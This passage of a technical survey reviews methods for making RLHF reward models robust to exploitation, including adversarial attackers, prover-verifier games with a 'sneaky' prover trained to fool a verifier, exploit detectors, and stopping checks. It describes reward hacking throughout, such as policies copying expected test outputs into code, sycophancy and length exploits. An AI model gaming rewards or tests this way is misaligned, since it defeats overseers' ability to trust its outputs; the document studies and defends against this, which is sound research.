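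Each round takes 224 GPU-hours, 192 for the attacker and 32 for the reward model. That is as much as an ordinary RLHF run, which trains one reward model and one policy.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Train the original reward model | 32 | 32 |
| First round: attacker and new reward model | 224 | 256 |
| Second round: attacker and new reward model | 224 | 480 |
| Train the final policy | 192 | 672 |

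The total matches the 672 GPU-hours that Bukharin and colleagues report, three times as many as ordinary RLHF uses. It excludes the second reward model, which would add 32 GPU-hours if developers had to train it. It also excludes the attack they use to decide when to stop. Training a fresh attacker against the reward model from the second round would take another 192 GPU-hours. Including both brings the total to 896 GPU-hours, four times as many as ordinary RLHF uses.

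On these figures, a round of iterated RLHF would need about as much compute as a round of Adv-RM, since both train one language model and one reward model. Iterated RLHF also needs new preference labels, which Adv-RM avoids by labelling its exploits automatically. But iterated RLHF produces a policy that developers might be able to use, while an Adv-RM attacker is useful only for generating bad answers.

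### Why exploits can remain after the attack fails

An attack that fails on all 128 prompts in a test set could still have a true success rate as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, policy training on 10,000 similar prompts would include about 230 on which the attack would succeed. Testing on more prompts would lower this limit, but only for that attacker.

Other attacks may still succeed at a high rate. Tamber and colleagues tested this by training reward models against some kinds of attack and measuring how well they resisted others. They trained each model once against a fixed set of attacks rather than in repeated rounds. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the versions trained at medium strength.

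| Trained against | Typos and crude word edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Context-fitting words | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Typos and crude word edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Small shifts in token representations | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
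| All four | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

The last column isn't comparable with the others. An inserted sentence succeeds if it raises a good response's score at all, whereas an edit succeeds only if it raises a rejected response's score above the chosen one's.

Training against typos lowered the success rate of typo attacks by 26 points and of gradient-guided swaps by 7. No method, including training against all four kinds of change, had much effect on attacks that used words that fit the context.

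The contrast was sharper after the strongest training against gradient-guided swaps. Typo attacks then succeeded only 30% of the time, while attacks using context-fitting words still succeeded 90% of the time. A developer who tested only with typos would think training had removed two-thirds of the problem.

Resistance to edits also did not reliably carry over to inserted sentences. Inserted sentences succeeded 2.3% of the time before a reward model was trained on small shifts in token representations, and 4.0%, 2.0% and 4.0% of the time after weak, medium and strong training, respectively. Tamber and colleagues ran the same tests on rerankers, which order search results, and found that weak training against typos raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21% to 29%.

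Training reward models against inserted sentences made them more resistant to edits, but the same training made rerankers slightly easier to attack with edits. Developers therefore have to measure how training against one type of attack affects their own model's resistance to others.

The size of the search also matters. Tamber and colleagues showed this on a retriever, a model that finds documents relevant to a query. They trained it heavily against typos, then attacked it with the search described earlier and with a smaller one that tried at most a sixteenth as many edits.

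| Model under attack | Smaller search | Larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Original retriever | 72% | 99.7% |
| Retriever trained against typos | 9% | 78% |

The problem looks almost solved when judged by the smaller search. Reward models could behave differently, but policy training can score very many responses, so testing with a small attack budget doesn't reliably show which exploits training might find.

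A loop could handle some of these attacks better than a single training run, because developers who saw that the attack still worked could add context-fitting words in the next round. But they would have to try that attack first, and Adv-RM's loop repeats the same kind of attack every round.

### Evidence from 20 rounds of adversarial data

Researchers have run similar loops on other language tasks, with people as the attackers. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) collected three rounds of examples for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one text follows from another. With each round, the models became more robust and the new test examples became harder.

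*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to 20 rounds. Crowdworkers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote statements that did or didn't follow from it, 550 statements per round. One group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained on all the adversarial data after every round. A second group tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote statements without seeing a model. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded statements on which too many disagreed.

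After each of the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements had the highest accuracy on a separate test set written by experts. Its accuracy then levelled off, and training on adversarial data gave better results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written to fool the changing model was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which puts that model's accuracy at about 79%. If the researchers had stopped after three or four rounds, they would have concluded that adversarial collection did harm.

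When Wallace and colleagues trained a different, newer model on each full dataset, it reached 83.1% with ordinary statements, 84.6% with statements aimed at the fixed model and 85.8% with statements aimed at the changing model. In this test, more than half of the improvement over ordinary data came from looking for hard examples, and the rest came from updating the model between rounds.

The rate at which people fooled the changing model fell over the 20 rounds, as in Adv-RM's loop. But the best model's accuracy on the expert test was still almost 9 points below the human accuracy of 93.2%, so it had many weaknesses left. The extra rounds improved the model on the ten paragraphs the loop covered but didn't make it more robust in general, since all the models did about equally well on two test sets from outside those paragraphs.

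This experiment is only indirect evidence about reward models, because nobody was training a policy against the model and people can invent new kinds of examples more freely than a trained attacker can. That freedom may be why 20 rounds remained useful. The adversarial statements were more varied than the ordinary ones, and their grammar grew more complex over the rounds, whereas Bukharin and colleagues suspect that Adv-RM's exploits are too similar to one another. However, each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

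### A procedure for deciding when to stop

Developers sometimes run rounds on a fixed schedule instead of basing them on a test of the reward model. Bai and colleagues, for example, followed a roughly weekly schedule. Wolf and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as widespread in industry, but the three papers they cite date from 2019 to 2022, so they aren't evidence of how often developers refresh their reward models now.

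The failures described above suggest five checks to run before ending the loop, with the cheaper ones first:

1. **Held-out exploit types.** Developers leave at least one known type of exploit out of the training data and test the new reward model on it. If unpunctuated answers were the held-out type, the original reward model would rank all of them wrongly, by definition. A retrained model that ranks 70% of them correctly has learned something more general than its training examples. If it still gets nearly all of them wrong, it will probably fail on other types that nobody has found yet.
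2. **A different attack method.** After a loop based on Adv-RM, this could be word edits or TOMPA's gibberish. Edits start from responses that people have already rejected, so they don't depend on a second reward model that may share the target's flaws.
3. **A larger budget.** Developers repeat the most successful attack with perhaps 16 times as many attempts. They should also record how many steps each success takes, because the number of steps can change a great deal while the success rate stays near 100%.
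4. **A fresh attacker.** An attacker left over from an earlier round has learned exploits that the reward model has since trained on, so its failure says little. A new one has to start from an ordinary language model and train against the latest reward model. In Adv-RM, it would ideally also have a new second reward model trained on different data.
5. **A gold check on new policy outputs.** Developers train a policy against the latest reward model for longer than they intend to in practice. People, or a judge model that has played no part in the loop, then compare its responses at several points with those of a policy trained against the previous round's reward model. The comparison shows whether the latest round improved the policy and when overoptimization begins.

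The gold check should count the most, because the loop exists to produce a better policy. It also needs a fairly large sample. With 128 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 4.4 percentage points, so a new policy that wins 55% of them could easily be no better than the old one. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 400 comparisons, ignoring ties.

By Adv-RM's figures, training a new attacker and a new policy takes 384 GPU-hours, more than a full round, but much of that work can be reused. If the attacker succeeds, its exploits become the data for the next round. If it fails and the other checks go well, developers can keep the policy from the gold check, using a version saved before its quality began to fall.

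Another round is worthwhile if any attack still finds exploits that policy training could plausibly reach, or if the latest round clearly improved the policy. Gibberish that an ordinary policy would almost never write is a weaker reason to continue, especially when the KL penalty is strong. If new exploits keep appearing but the policies no longer improve, developers may gain more from changing the attack method, collecting different labels or using a larger reward model than from running another round with the same setup.

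A set of checks also becomes less informative once developers train on the exploits it found, because the reward model's performance on those exploits no longer shows how it handles unfamiliar ones. The next time they decide whether to stop, developers need a new held-out type of exploit and, ideally, an attack method that the loop hasn't used before.

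## Training the policy and the evaluator at the same time

In the loops described so far, the policy trains against a fixed reward model until the round ends. Wolf and colleagues trained each policy for 6,000 steps, so an exploit discovered at step 1,000 could go on earning reward for another 5,000. Other methods update the evaluator (a reward model or another network that judges responses) while the policy is still training. An exploit may then stop earning reward within a few steps, before it spreads through the policy's responses. *CoRe* (2026) does this for video by continually refitting a reward model on the generator's latest samples.

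The drawback is that the reward changes while the policy is learning from it, so a rising score may mean that the policy has improved or that the evaluator has become more lenient. If the evaluator learns too slowly, the policy exploits it, and if it learns too quickly, it may give everything the policy writes a similarly low score, leaving the policy with no signal for how to improve. Even when the two are well matched, they can cycle without converging, as in the earlier example with length.

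Frequent updates also require labels faster than people can supply them. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier system, URPO, in which rewards generated by the model itself often failed to produce a reliable evaluator. They conclude that external human preferences are still necessary. The methods below differ mainly in what they use in place of new human labels.

### Reference answers against the policy's answers

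*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) uses reference answers. The researchers had GPT-4 write an answer to each of 20,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, and they labelled it as better than whatever the policy wrote for the same prompt. Their method, APO, sets up this game:

minimize over r the maximum over π of [average r for the policy's answers − average r for the reference answers]

The policy π tries to raise the scores of its own answers, while the reward model r tries to widen the gap in favour of the references. One constraint keeps the policy near the starting policy, and another keeps the reward model's predictions close to human preferences. In practice the two sides take turns, and each trains for one pass over its data while the other stays fixed. The reward model minimizes

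loss = L(reference preferred to policy's answer) + w · L(chosen preferred to rejected)

where L is the Bradley-Terry loss, the second term covers ordinary human preference pairs, and w sets their weight.

The label on the first kind of pair was reasonable in 2023, when GPT-4 wrote one answer and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the other. It becomes less reliable as the policy improves, and once the policy's answers are as good as the references, about half of these labels are wrong, ignoring ties. If the two sets of answers were indistinguishable, the errors would cancel, because the same text would be labeled better as often as worse. But equally good answers usually differ in style, and the reward model can lower its loss by learning to recognize the style.

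Suppose the references always use bullet points and the policy never does. The reward model can then rank every reference above the policy's answer just by rewarding bullet points, and the first term of the loss would widen that gap without limit if the ordinary pairs didn't restrain it. If people don't care about bullet points, and every ordinary pair has one answer with them and one without, the loss is lowest when bullet points are worth 1.1 points at w = 1 and 0.2 points at w = 9. The bias shrinks as w grows but never disappears, so a policy that writes better answers than the references still loses points for leaving out bullet points.

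The ordinary pairs are one of three safeguards for the reward model. The second is the Bradley-Terry loss, whose gradient shrinks as the gap widens, whereas the raw difference in the game's formula has the same gradient at any gap. The third is to retrain the reward model from the base model each time. The researchers tested removing each safeguard. The calibration error in the table measures how far the predicted preference probabilities are from the actual frequencies.

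| Reward model | Accuracy on test pairs | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary pairs only | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| APO, first pass | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| APO without the ordinary pairs | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| APO with the raw difference as its loss | 63.9% | 0.067 |
| APO, third pass | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| APO, third pass, continued from the previous reward model | 64.2% | 0.093 |

Without the ordinary pairs, the reward model was too inaccurate to train a policy. Continuing from the previous reward model produced the highest-scoring policy in the second pass but failed in the third, so a developer who stopped after two passes would have preferred this method.

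APO also improved the policies. When the researchers trained a policy with DPO, its answers beat the starting policy's 74% of the time with APO's reward model, up from 69% with the ordinary one. GPT-4's 20,000 answers are additional supervision, although the researchers describe this as a gain without additional annotation. The adversarial game also had little opportunity to go wrong, because they didn't use online reinforcement learning and ran more than one pass only with a mild method that fine-tunes the policy on the best of four samples.

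### Cooper's correct answers and deliberate mistakes

In mathematics, the label can depend on whether an answer is correct rather than on who wrote it. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the policy and the reward model in every training step. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem. The reward model, which is also given the known answer, scores them, and the policy trains on the scores. The reward model then trains on one new pair per problem.

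Cooper picks the better solution in the pair at random from the policy's solutions that Math-Verify, a rule-based program, accepts as correct. When Hong and colleagues tested Math-Verify, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones, because it often failed to read answers in unexpected formats. To make the worse solution, an assistant language model rewrites the chosen one so that it reaches a wrong answer. If Math-Verify accepts the rewritten version, the assistant tries again, and Cooper skips the problem if it can't build a valid pair.

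The check on the rewritten solution is weaker than the check on the original. In the same test, 204 of the 738 solutions that Math-Verify rejected (28%) were correct. The error rate here is probably much lower, since the assistant is told to introduce a mistake, but a rewrite that changes only the format of the answer could still pass the check.

Cooper also never uses the policy's own wrong solutions as the rejected response. This avoids punishing correct solutions that Math-Verify can't read, but when the policy finds an exploit, that exploit doesn't enter the reward model's training data. Any protection has to come indirectly, from repeatedly training the reward model to separate the policy's current correct solutions from close copies with wrong answers.

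Cooper still protected well against reward hacking in the experiments. Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and tracked its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, as the average reward jumped to nearly 1.0, its maximum. With Cooper, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05%.

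The policy probably kept getting worse after the fall at step 120. Training on 10,000 problems for 10 epochs in batches of 512 takes about 195 steps, and in the paper's final results the policy trained against the fixed reward model scores 29.70% on MATH500, down from 54.63% before training. The paper reports that this policy averages 38.91% over five benchmarks, but the five scores it lists average 29.17%.

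Cooper's advantage over using Math-Verify directly as the reward was much smaller. The policy trained with Math-Verify scored 57.55% on MATH500 and averaged 57.48% over the five benchmarks, compared with Cooper's 58.05% and 58.02%. A half-point difference could easily disappear in another training run. Updating the reward model prevented a collapse, but a developer with a reliable checker could have avoided it by using the checker as the reward instead.

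The updates did not damage the reward model's general accuracy. On VerifyBench, a benchmark for judging whether solutions are correct, its accuracy stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout the run. This suggests that the reward can change during training without becoming unstable, at least when nearly all the labels are correct.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Unlike Cooper, which has no attacker, the method in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains an attacker and a useful policy together. A prover writes solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a smaller language model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prompt assigns the prover one of two roles, helpful or sneaky. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier in either role, but its solution must be correct in the helpful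 role and incorrect in the sneaky one.

The reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for its batch. If a correct solution scores 0.6 above the average, the helpful prover gets 0.6 for it and the sneaky prover gets −0.6. For an incorrect solution with the same score, the rewards are swapped. Either prover gets −1 for any solution at or below the average, so being convincing takes priority over fitting the role.

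Kirchner and colleagues also tried the reverse priority, with a fixed penalty of −2 for any solution that didn't fit its role. The sneaky prover then didn't consistently need more steps to fool the verifier in later rounds. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics. APO's reward model can also rely on style when the policy's style differs from the references'.

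The verifier and prover train in alternating rounds. Each round starts with fresh copies of both, and only the training data changes. The verifier trains first, on an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trains against the new verifier, which stays fixed until the next round. This method catches exploits more slowly than Cooper does, but it makes forgetting less likely because every verifier trains on the earlier attacks.

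Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. To check that this was not a side effect of one network playing both roles, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers with three different rewards. A verifier built with 1% of the prover's computing power resisted all three for 8,000 steps in every round after the first. Two of the attackers could fool a verifier built with 0.1% until the fifth and last round.

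Training went badly with both the smallest and the largest verifiers. When the verifier had only 0.01% of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the provers were weak. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes more easily. Kirchner and colleagues note that poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

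Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. They became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A prover trained only to be correct solved more problems than the helpful prover, but it eventually wrote solutions that people could hardly follow.

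In another experiment, closer to ordinary RLHF, they removed the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. They stopped each round once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, and added solutions from the whole run to the verifier's data. Overoptimization generally began later in each new round, and medium-sized verifiers improved the most. However, these verifiers did not always become more robust against the attackers trained with the other rewards, and people were no better at judging the solutions.

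The method needs known answers to reward the sneaky prover for being wrong and to balance the verifier's data. Kirchner and colleagues expect it to be less useful where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect, though they suggest that clear writing learned on checkable problems might carry over to others.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy. Following a proposal by Kirchner and colleagues, it trains one model to find the correct solution and a second to rewrite it in a form that a weaker verifier can check. It reports stable training and no loss of accuracy from making the solutions easier to check.

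### Evaluators that judge each step

Other recent methods train an evaluator on individual reasoning steps. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, a generator adds errors to correct steps. It earns 1 point for an error the reward model misses, 0 for one it catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. The two models take turns training, with five gradient updates each. Half of the reward model's data consists of correct steps, and the other half comes from the current generator and its earlier versions.

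A program labels the new step by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with those of a reference solution. The program could therefore mark a correct step as an error if it takes a different approach. The generator would earn a point whenever the reward model rightly accepted such a step, and the reward model would learn to reject unusual but valid reasoning.

To prevent cycling, the method uses optimistic gradients, which take the previous gradient into account:

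new position = position − η · (2 · current gradient − previous gradient)

In the earlier game with payoff xy, ordinary steps of size 0.1 each moved both sides 0.5% further from the equilibrium. Optimistic steps of the same size eventually each bring them about 0.5% closer, so after 1,000 steps less than 1% of the distance remains. The method also adds a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output to both sides' objectives. The paper proves convergence under these conditions, but only for the probabilities that the models assign, not for their weights. The researchers don't claim that training a neural network this way finds the equilibrium.

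They report that solvers guided by this reward model were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average than with the strongest competing reward model. Their listed scores for four solvers suggest a smaller gain of about 2.3 points if every benchmark is weighted equally. For one solver, the published averages differ by 12.6 points even though the scores on each benchmark differ by at most 6.4. The test was also undemanding, because the reward model only had to choose among at most five candidates for each step. No policy was trained against it, so the result provides little evidence about its resistance to overoptimization.

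*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy against a second language model, the discriminator. Each solution is cut into slices of at most about 320 tokens, and the discriminator marks each slice as sound or unsound. The policy earns 1 point for a correct final answer, plus the share of its slices marked sound. A wrong answer with every slice marked sound therefore earns as much as a correct answer with none, so a lenient discriminator could do considerable harm.

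The discriminator earns reward for distinguishing the policy's slices from slices of reference solutions, which creates the same problem as in APO once the policy reasons as well as the references do. A second reward, with half the weight, encourages verdicts that match the correctness of the final answer. This is meant to keep the discriminator from drifting towards approving everything, but it also discourages approving a sound step in a solution that later goes wrong.

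Joint training raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, problems from a US mathematics competition, from 54.0% to 61.3%, and one 8-billion-parameter model's from 43.7% to 53.7%. Both gains are measured against the model before training, so they include any improvement that ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems would have produced.

### A detector on top of a frozen reward model

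In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a detector for its exploits. The attacker, called the Hacker, is a language model that starts as a copy of the initial policy. The detector, called the Auditor, is a small network that takes as input the activations in the reward model's next-to-last layer, from which the reward model computes its score. The Auditor outputs its confidence, between 0 and 1, that a response is genuinely good.

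For good examples, the Auditor trains on responses that people preferred and that also pass a test specific to the task. Its bad examples come from the Hacker, whose high-scoring responses might be good, so Beigi and colleagues filter them using two measurements. C is the cosine of the angle between two directions in the reward model's activations, one from the rejected response to the chosen one and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's. It is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are unrelated. The other measurement, G, is how far the Hacker's response outscores the chosen one, relative to the gap between chosen and rejected:

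G = max(0, [r(Hacker) − r(chosen)] / |r(chosen) − r(rejected)|)

S = (1 − C) · G

A high S means the Hacker's response is suspicious. Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2, the rejected one 0.4 and the Hacker's 2.0, so G is 1. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's response improved on the rejected one in much the same way as the chosen response did, and S is only 0.1. If C is 0.1, the score rose for some other reason, and S is 0.9.

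The filter needs no human labels for the Hacker's responses, but it can be wrong in both directions. A response may be better in a way the chosen one was not, and an exploit that exaggerates something people like, such as detail, may have a high C. G also becomes very large when the chosen and rejected responses have almost the same score. If their scores differ by 0.01, a Hacker's response that scores 0.5 above the chosen one has a G of 50.

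Beigi and colleagues found that most of the filter's benefit came from G. They measured how often the Auditor ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 82% with the full filter, 78% with only G, 70% with only C and 74% with no filter.

The Hacker trains to maximize

r + 0.5 · log(Auditor's confidence) − 0.1 · KL

The Hacker loses only 0.05 points if the Auditor's confidence in a response is 0.9, but 2.3 points if it is 0.01. The Hacker therefore has to find responses that fool both the reward model and the Auditor.

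Once this game ends, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train the final policy on

gated reward = r · (confidence)^γ

The Auditor's confidence averaged 0.89 on 500 genuine responses and 0.21 on 500 exploits. The reward model could barely distinguish the two groups, with average scores of 0.91 and 0.89. With γ = 2, a response keeps 79% of its reward at a confidence of 0.89 and 4% at 0.21. In tests, this gating reduced exploitation more than retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses did.

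The multiplication makes sense only if scores are positive. A response with a score of −2 and a confidence of 0.1 would have a gated reward of −0.02, so the Auditor's low confidence would raise its reward. Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix where zero is, so developers need to move the scores to a positive scale before multiplying.

The game between the Hacker and the Auditor uses three stabilizers:

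- **Gated updates.** For the first 200 steps, the Auditor updates once for every five Hacker updates. After that, it updates only while its average confidence in the Hacker's recent responses is above 0.5, which means that the Hacker is fooling it. Otherwise it waits for the Hacker to catch up.
- **Replay of old exploits.** A buffer holds up to 1,000 suspicious responses that the Auditor failed to catch, and some of them return in later training batches. When the buffer is full, those that the Auditor now recognizes easily make way for new ones.
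- **A slowly averaged target.** The Hacker trains against a running average of the Auditor's weights, which moves only 0.5% of the way towards the current weights at each update. A sudden change in the Auditor takes about 140 updates to show half its effect, so the Hacker can't chase every fluctuation.

Beigi and colleagues varied each setting and measured how often the final policy cheated on coding tasks, for example by writing the expected test outputs into its program. The rate was 18.4% with the standard settings. It rose to 25.5% without the first 200 steps on the fixed schedule, to 25.0% with a buffer of 250 responses and to 21.5% when the average moved twice as fast.

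The final policy still trains against a fixed evaluator. Beigi and colleagues argue that an Auditor trained against a dedicated Hacker can withstand ordinary policy training, which applies less pressure. That is plausible, but the policy may still find a flaw the Hacker missed. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations, so developers can't use it with a reward model that returns only scores.

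### Signs of trouble and what to do about them

In joint training, the average reward doesn't reliably measure progress, because it depends on both the policy and the evaluator. Developers need a measure that neither the policy nor the evaluator is trained on, such as accuracy on problems with known answers or regular comparisons by people. They also need to test the evaluator on a fixed set of ordinary pairs and known exploits. The table lists the main warning signs.

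| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is close to its maximum while outside quality stalls or falls | The policy has found an exploit, and the evaluator is learning too slowly | Return to an earlier policy, label the exploit and update the evaluator more often |
| The evaluator rejects everything the policy writes | The evaluator is learning too quickly or has learned to recognize the policy's style | Pause its updates, and add good responses from the policy and ordinary preference pairs to its data |
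| Exploits from earlier in training work again | The evaluator has forgotten them | Replay old exploits, or retrain the evaluator from the base model on all the data |
| Both sides keep returning to the same behaviour | Each overreacts to the other's latest change | Use smaller steps, optimistic gradients or a slowly averaged target |
| The evaluator gives every response a middling score | Its own reward favours cautious scores | Reward it only for scores close to the correct verdict |
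| The policy writes empty or obviously wrong answers | The policy earns reward for making the evaluator's task easy | Stop training the evaluator on pairs in which both answers are wrong |

An evaluator that rejects everything is easy to overlook when policy training rescales the rewards. For each problem, Cooper's policy training scores 16 solutions, subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If half the solutions score 0.010 and the other half 0.012, the rescaled rewards are −1 and 1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. Tiny differences that may be pure noise can then cause large policy updates. Developers should therefore log the spread of the scores before rescaling.

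Old exploits can also return even when the evaluator hasn't forgotten anything. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* uses a separate language model to find exploits among the responses that training is currently reinforcing and write a rule against each one. A judge model then penalizes later responses that break these rules. The method drops a rule once the policy no longer breaks it, but the reward model may still overrate the exploit. The policy can then be rewarded for it again until the language model detects it and restores the rule. Occasionally testing the policy against dropped rules would catch the exploit's return sooner.

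The last two rows come from *$V_1$* (2026), which trains one language model both to write solutions and to judge them. If the judging reward is 1 minus the squared distance between the score and the correct verdict of 0 or 1, a score of 0.5 always earns 0.75. A guess of 0 or 1 that is right half the time averages only 0.5, so an unsure model learns to answer 0.5 every time. The empty answers arise because a model that judges its own solutions can earn an easy reward by writing nothing and correctly marking the result as wrong.

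A failure is hardest to notice when every training measure looks good. Wang and colleagues warn that the policy and the evaluator may settle on exploitation that is merely better hidden. On maths problems, checking against known answers would expose it. For open-ended writing, people would have to compare new responses with those from an earlier checkpoint without seeing the evaluator's scores.

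## How much overoptimization the loop removes

Retraining on exploits lets policy training run longer before quality falls, but it doesn't eliminate overoptimization. Bukharin and colleagues found that policies trained against Adv-RM's reward models improved on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as usual, although in simulation their best quality rose only slightly. Beigi and colleagues measured three kinds of exploitation and found that retraining removed roughly 40% to 80% of the increase caused by policy training.

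### Ways to measure the effect

In the fairest test, developers train one policy against the ordinary reward model and another against the retrained one, then compare their gold rewards at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Equal divergence matters because retraining can also make the policy move away from its starting point more slowly. If the retrained model gives responses more similar scores, the KL penalty has more influence, and the policy takes more steps to reach the same exploit.

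Counting the training steps before quality falls is easier because it needs only saved checkpoints and a judge, but a reward model can look better protected just because the policy changes more slowly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a version of this measure because it has no gold score. It has GPT-4 compare the policy's responses with the starting policy's throughout training, and treats a falling win rate as the start of overoptimization.

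The best quality reached during training matters most to developers who can measure quality often, because they can keep that checkpoint. Developers who can't may not notice the decline, so final quality matters more to them.

Developers can also track how often the policy uses a known exploit, such as copying the expected test outputs into its code. This is the most specific measure, but it misses any exploit nobody has thought to count. The timing of overoptimization also varies by exploit. Beigi and colleagues found that quality diverged from the reward model's score late in training for sycophancy, early for answer length, and earliest and most abruptly for cheating on code tests.

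In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score, d(α − β log d), peaks where log d = α/β − 1, at a value of β · d. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises the best gold score by 25%, from 1.79 to 2.24. A reward model that lets the policy move twice as far in nats before quality falls should therefore also raise the policy's best quality noticeably, unless α falls too.

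### Why a lower attack success rate is not enough

An attack success rate covers only the exploits one attacker can find, and the policy may never reach those exploits or may learn different ones. A reward model can also resist attacks because it has over-corrected, which would make it worse for training.

A reward model can become resistant to an attack without making the policy trained on it much better. In Adv-RM, the attack no longer worked after two rounds, yet retraining gave only a small improvement in the highest quality the policy reached.

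Tamber and colleagues found something similar when they strengthened their training. Going from medium to high strength reduced the success rate of typo attacks from 67% to 30%, and of gradient-guided token swaps from 68% to 42%, in each case for a reward model trained against that attack. But when they trained policies against reward models that combined all their methods, a judge had no significant preference between the policies from the medium-strength and high-strength versions. The comparison is indirect because the attack figures come from 3-billion-parameter models and the policy results from 8-billion-parameter models.

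A weaker attacker can be nearly as useful as a stronger one. Beigi and colleagues trained their attacker, the Hacker, with three different objectives, then used each version to train the detector that protects the final policy. The worst objective's verified exploit yield was 38% lower than the best's (0.44 versus 0.71), but the final exploitation rate, apparently for sycophancy, was only 3.4 percentage points higher (39.8% versus 36.4%).

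### What Adv-RM changes in policy training

Bukharin and colleagues tested Adv-RM's reward models by training 8-billion-parameter policies against them. In simulation, they repeated each run with three random seeds and measured quality with the gold reward. A second experiment used real preference data, and Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model scored the policies on 128 held-out prompts.

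With an ordinary reward model, the policy peaked after 50 steps in simulation and after about 80 steps with real data. In the real-data experiment, Adv-RM's policies improved on the starting policy for two to three times as long as with ordinary RLHF, which could mean that quality was still rising or only that it stayed above its starting level. The paper's introduction gives the less cautious figure of three times as many steps with no sign of overoptimization.

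In simulation, Adv-RM gave a higher final gold reward with little decline, and the policy did not drift much towards longer answers. The best quality improved only slightly, so a developer who could measure quality reliably and stopped an ordinary run at step 50 would have lost little. For that developer, tripling the compute mainly protects against stopping too late.

Under the formula from Gao and colleagues, training could last longer without reaching a much higher peak if Adv-RM lowers α as well as β, or if the policy moves more slowly. The longer training and the small gain in best quality also come from different experiments, so they may be less closely related than they appear. Plotting quality against KL divergence instead of training steps would help distinguish these explanations.

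Bukharin and colleagues also compared Adv-RM with three other approaches:

- Averaging the scores of several reward models.
- Subtracting a multiple of the models' disagreement from that average.
- RRM, which adds training pairs made by matching prompts with unrelated responses.

In simulation, Adv-RM did at least as well as all three alternatives. The disagreement penalty's weak result fits the paper's finding that disagreement is almost unrelated to quality on ordinary responses, where a penalty would mostly add noise.

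RRM was competitive with Adv-RM in the experiment with real data, though training was much more stable with Adv-RM. RRM also uses less compute because it needs no attacker. The largest version tested added five times the original amount of data. If compute grows in proportion to the data, training that reward model and one policy would take about 384 GPU-hours, compared with 672 for Adv-RM. The two methods can be combined, since the unrelated responses RRM adds and the exploits Adv-RM deliberately finds cover different mistakes.

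### REFORM under mild optimization

Pathmanathan and Huang tested whether policies trained with REFORM's reward model became less harmful without losing readability or variety. Their main tests used PKU BeaverTails, and Gemini rated each response from 1 for a complete refusal to 5 for fully carrying out a harmful request. They tried three ways of using the reward model:

| Method | How it uses the reward model | Result compared with the original reward model |
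|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 sampling | Picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses | Slightly less harmful, equally readable |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | Scores responses throughout training, with early stopping | Slightly less harmful and equally readable, with more varied wording but less varied meaning |
| DPO | Labels pairs of responses from the starting policy | Slightly less harmful and equally readable, but slightly less varied on both measures |

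None of these tests optimizes very hard against the reward model. Best-of-16 sampling gives a KL divergence from the starting policy of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats. Gao and colleagues went as far as n = 60,000, which allows about 10 nats. In the DPO test, the reward model only labelled responses from the starting policy, so training did not search for new responses with higher scores. PPO does search for them, but early stopping can end the run before overoptimization begins.

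The quality measure is also narrow, because a policy that refused every request would get the best possible harmfulness score even if many refusals were unnecessary. The results therefore show that REFORM's data did no obvious damage and slightly reduced harmful answers, but they don't show how much longer training could safely continue.

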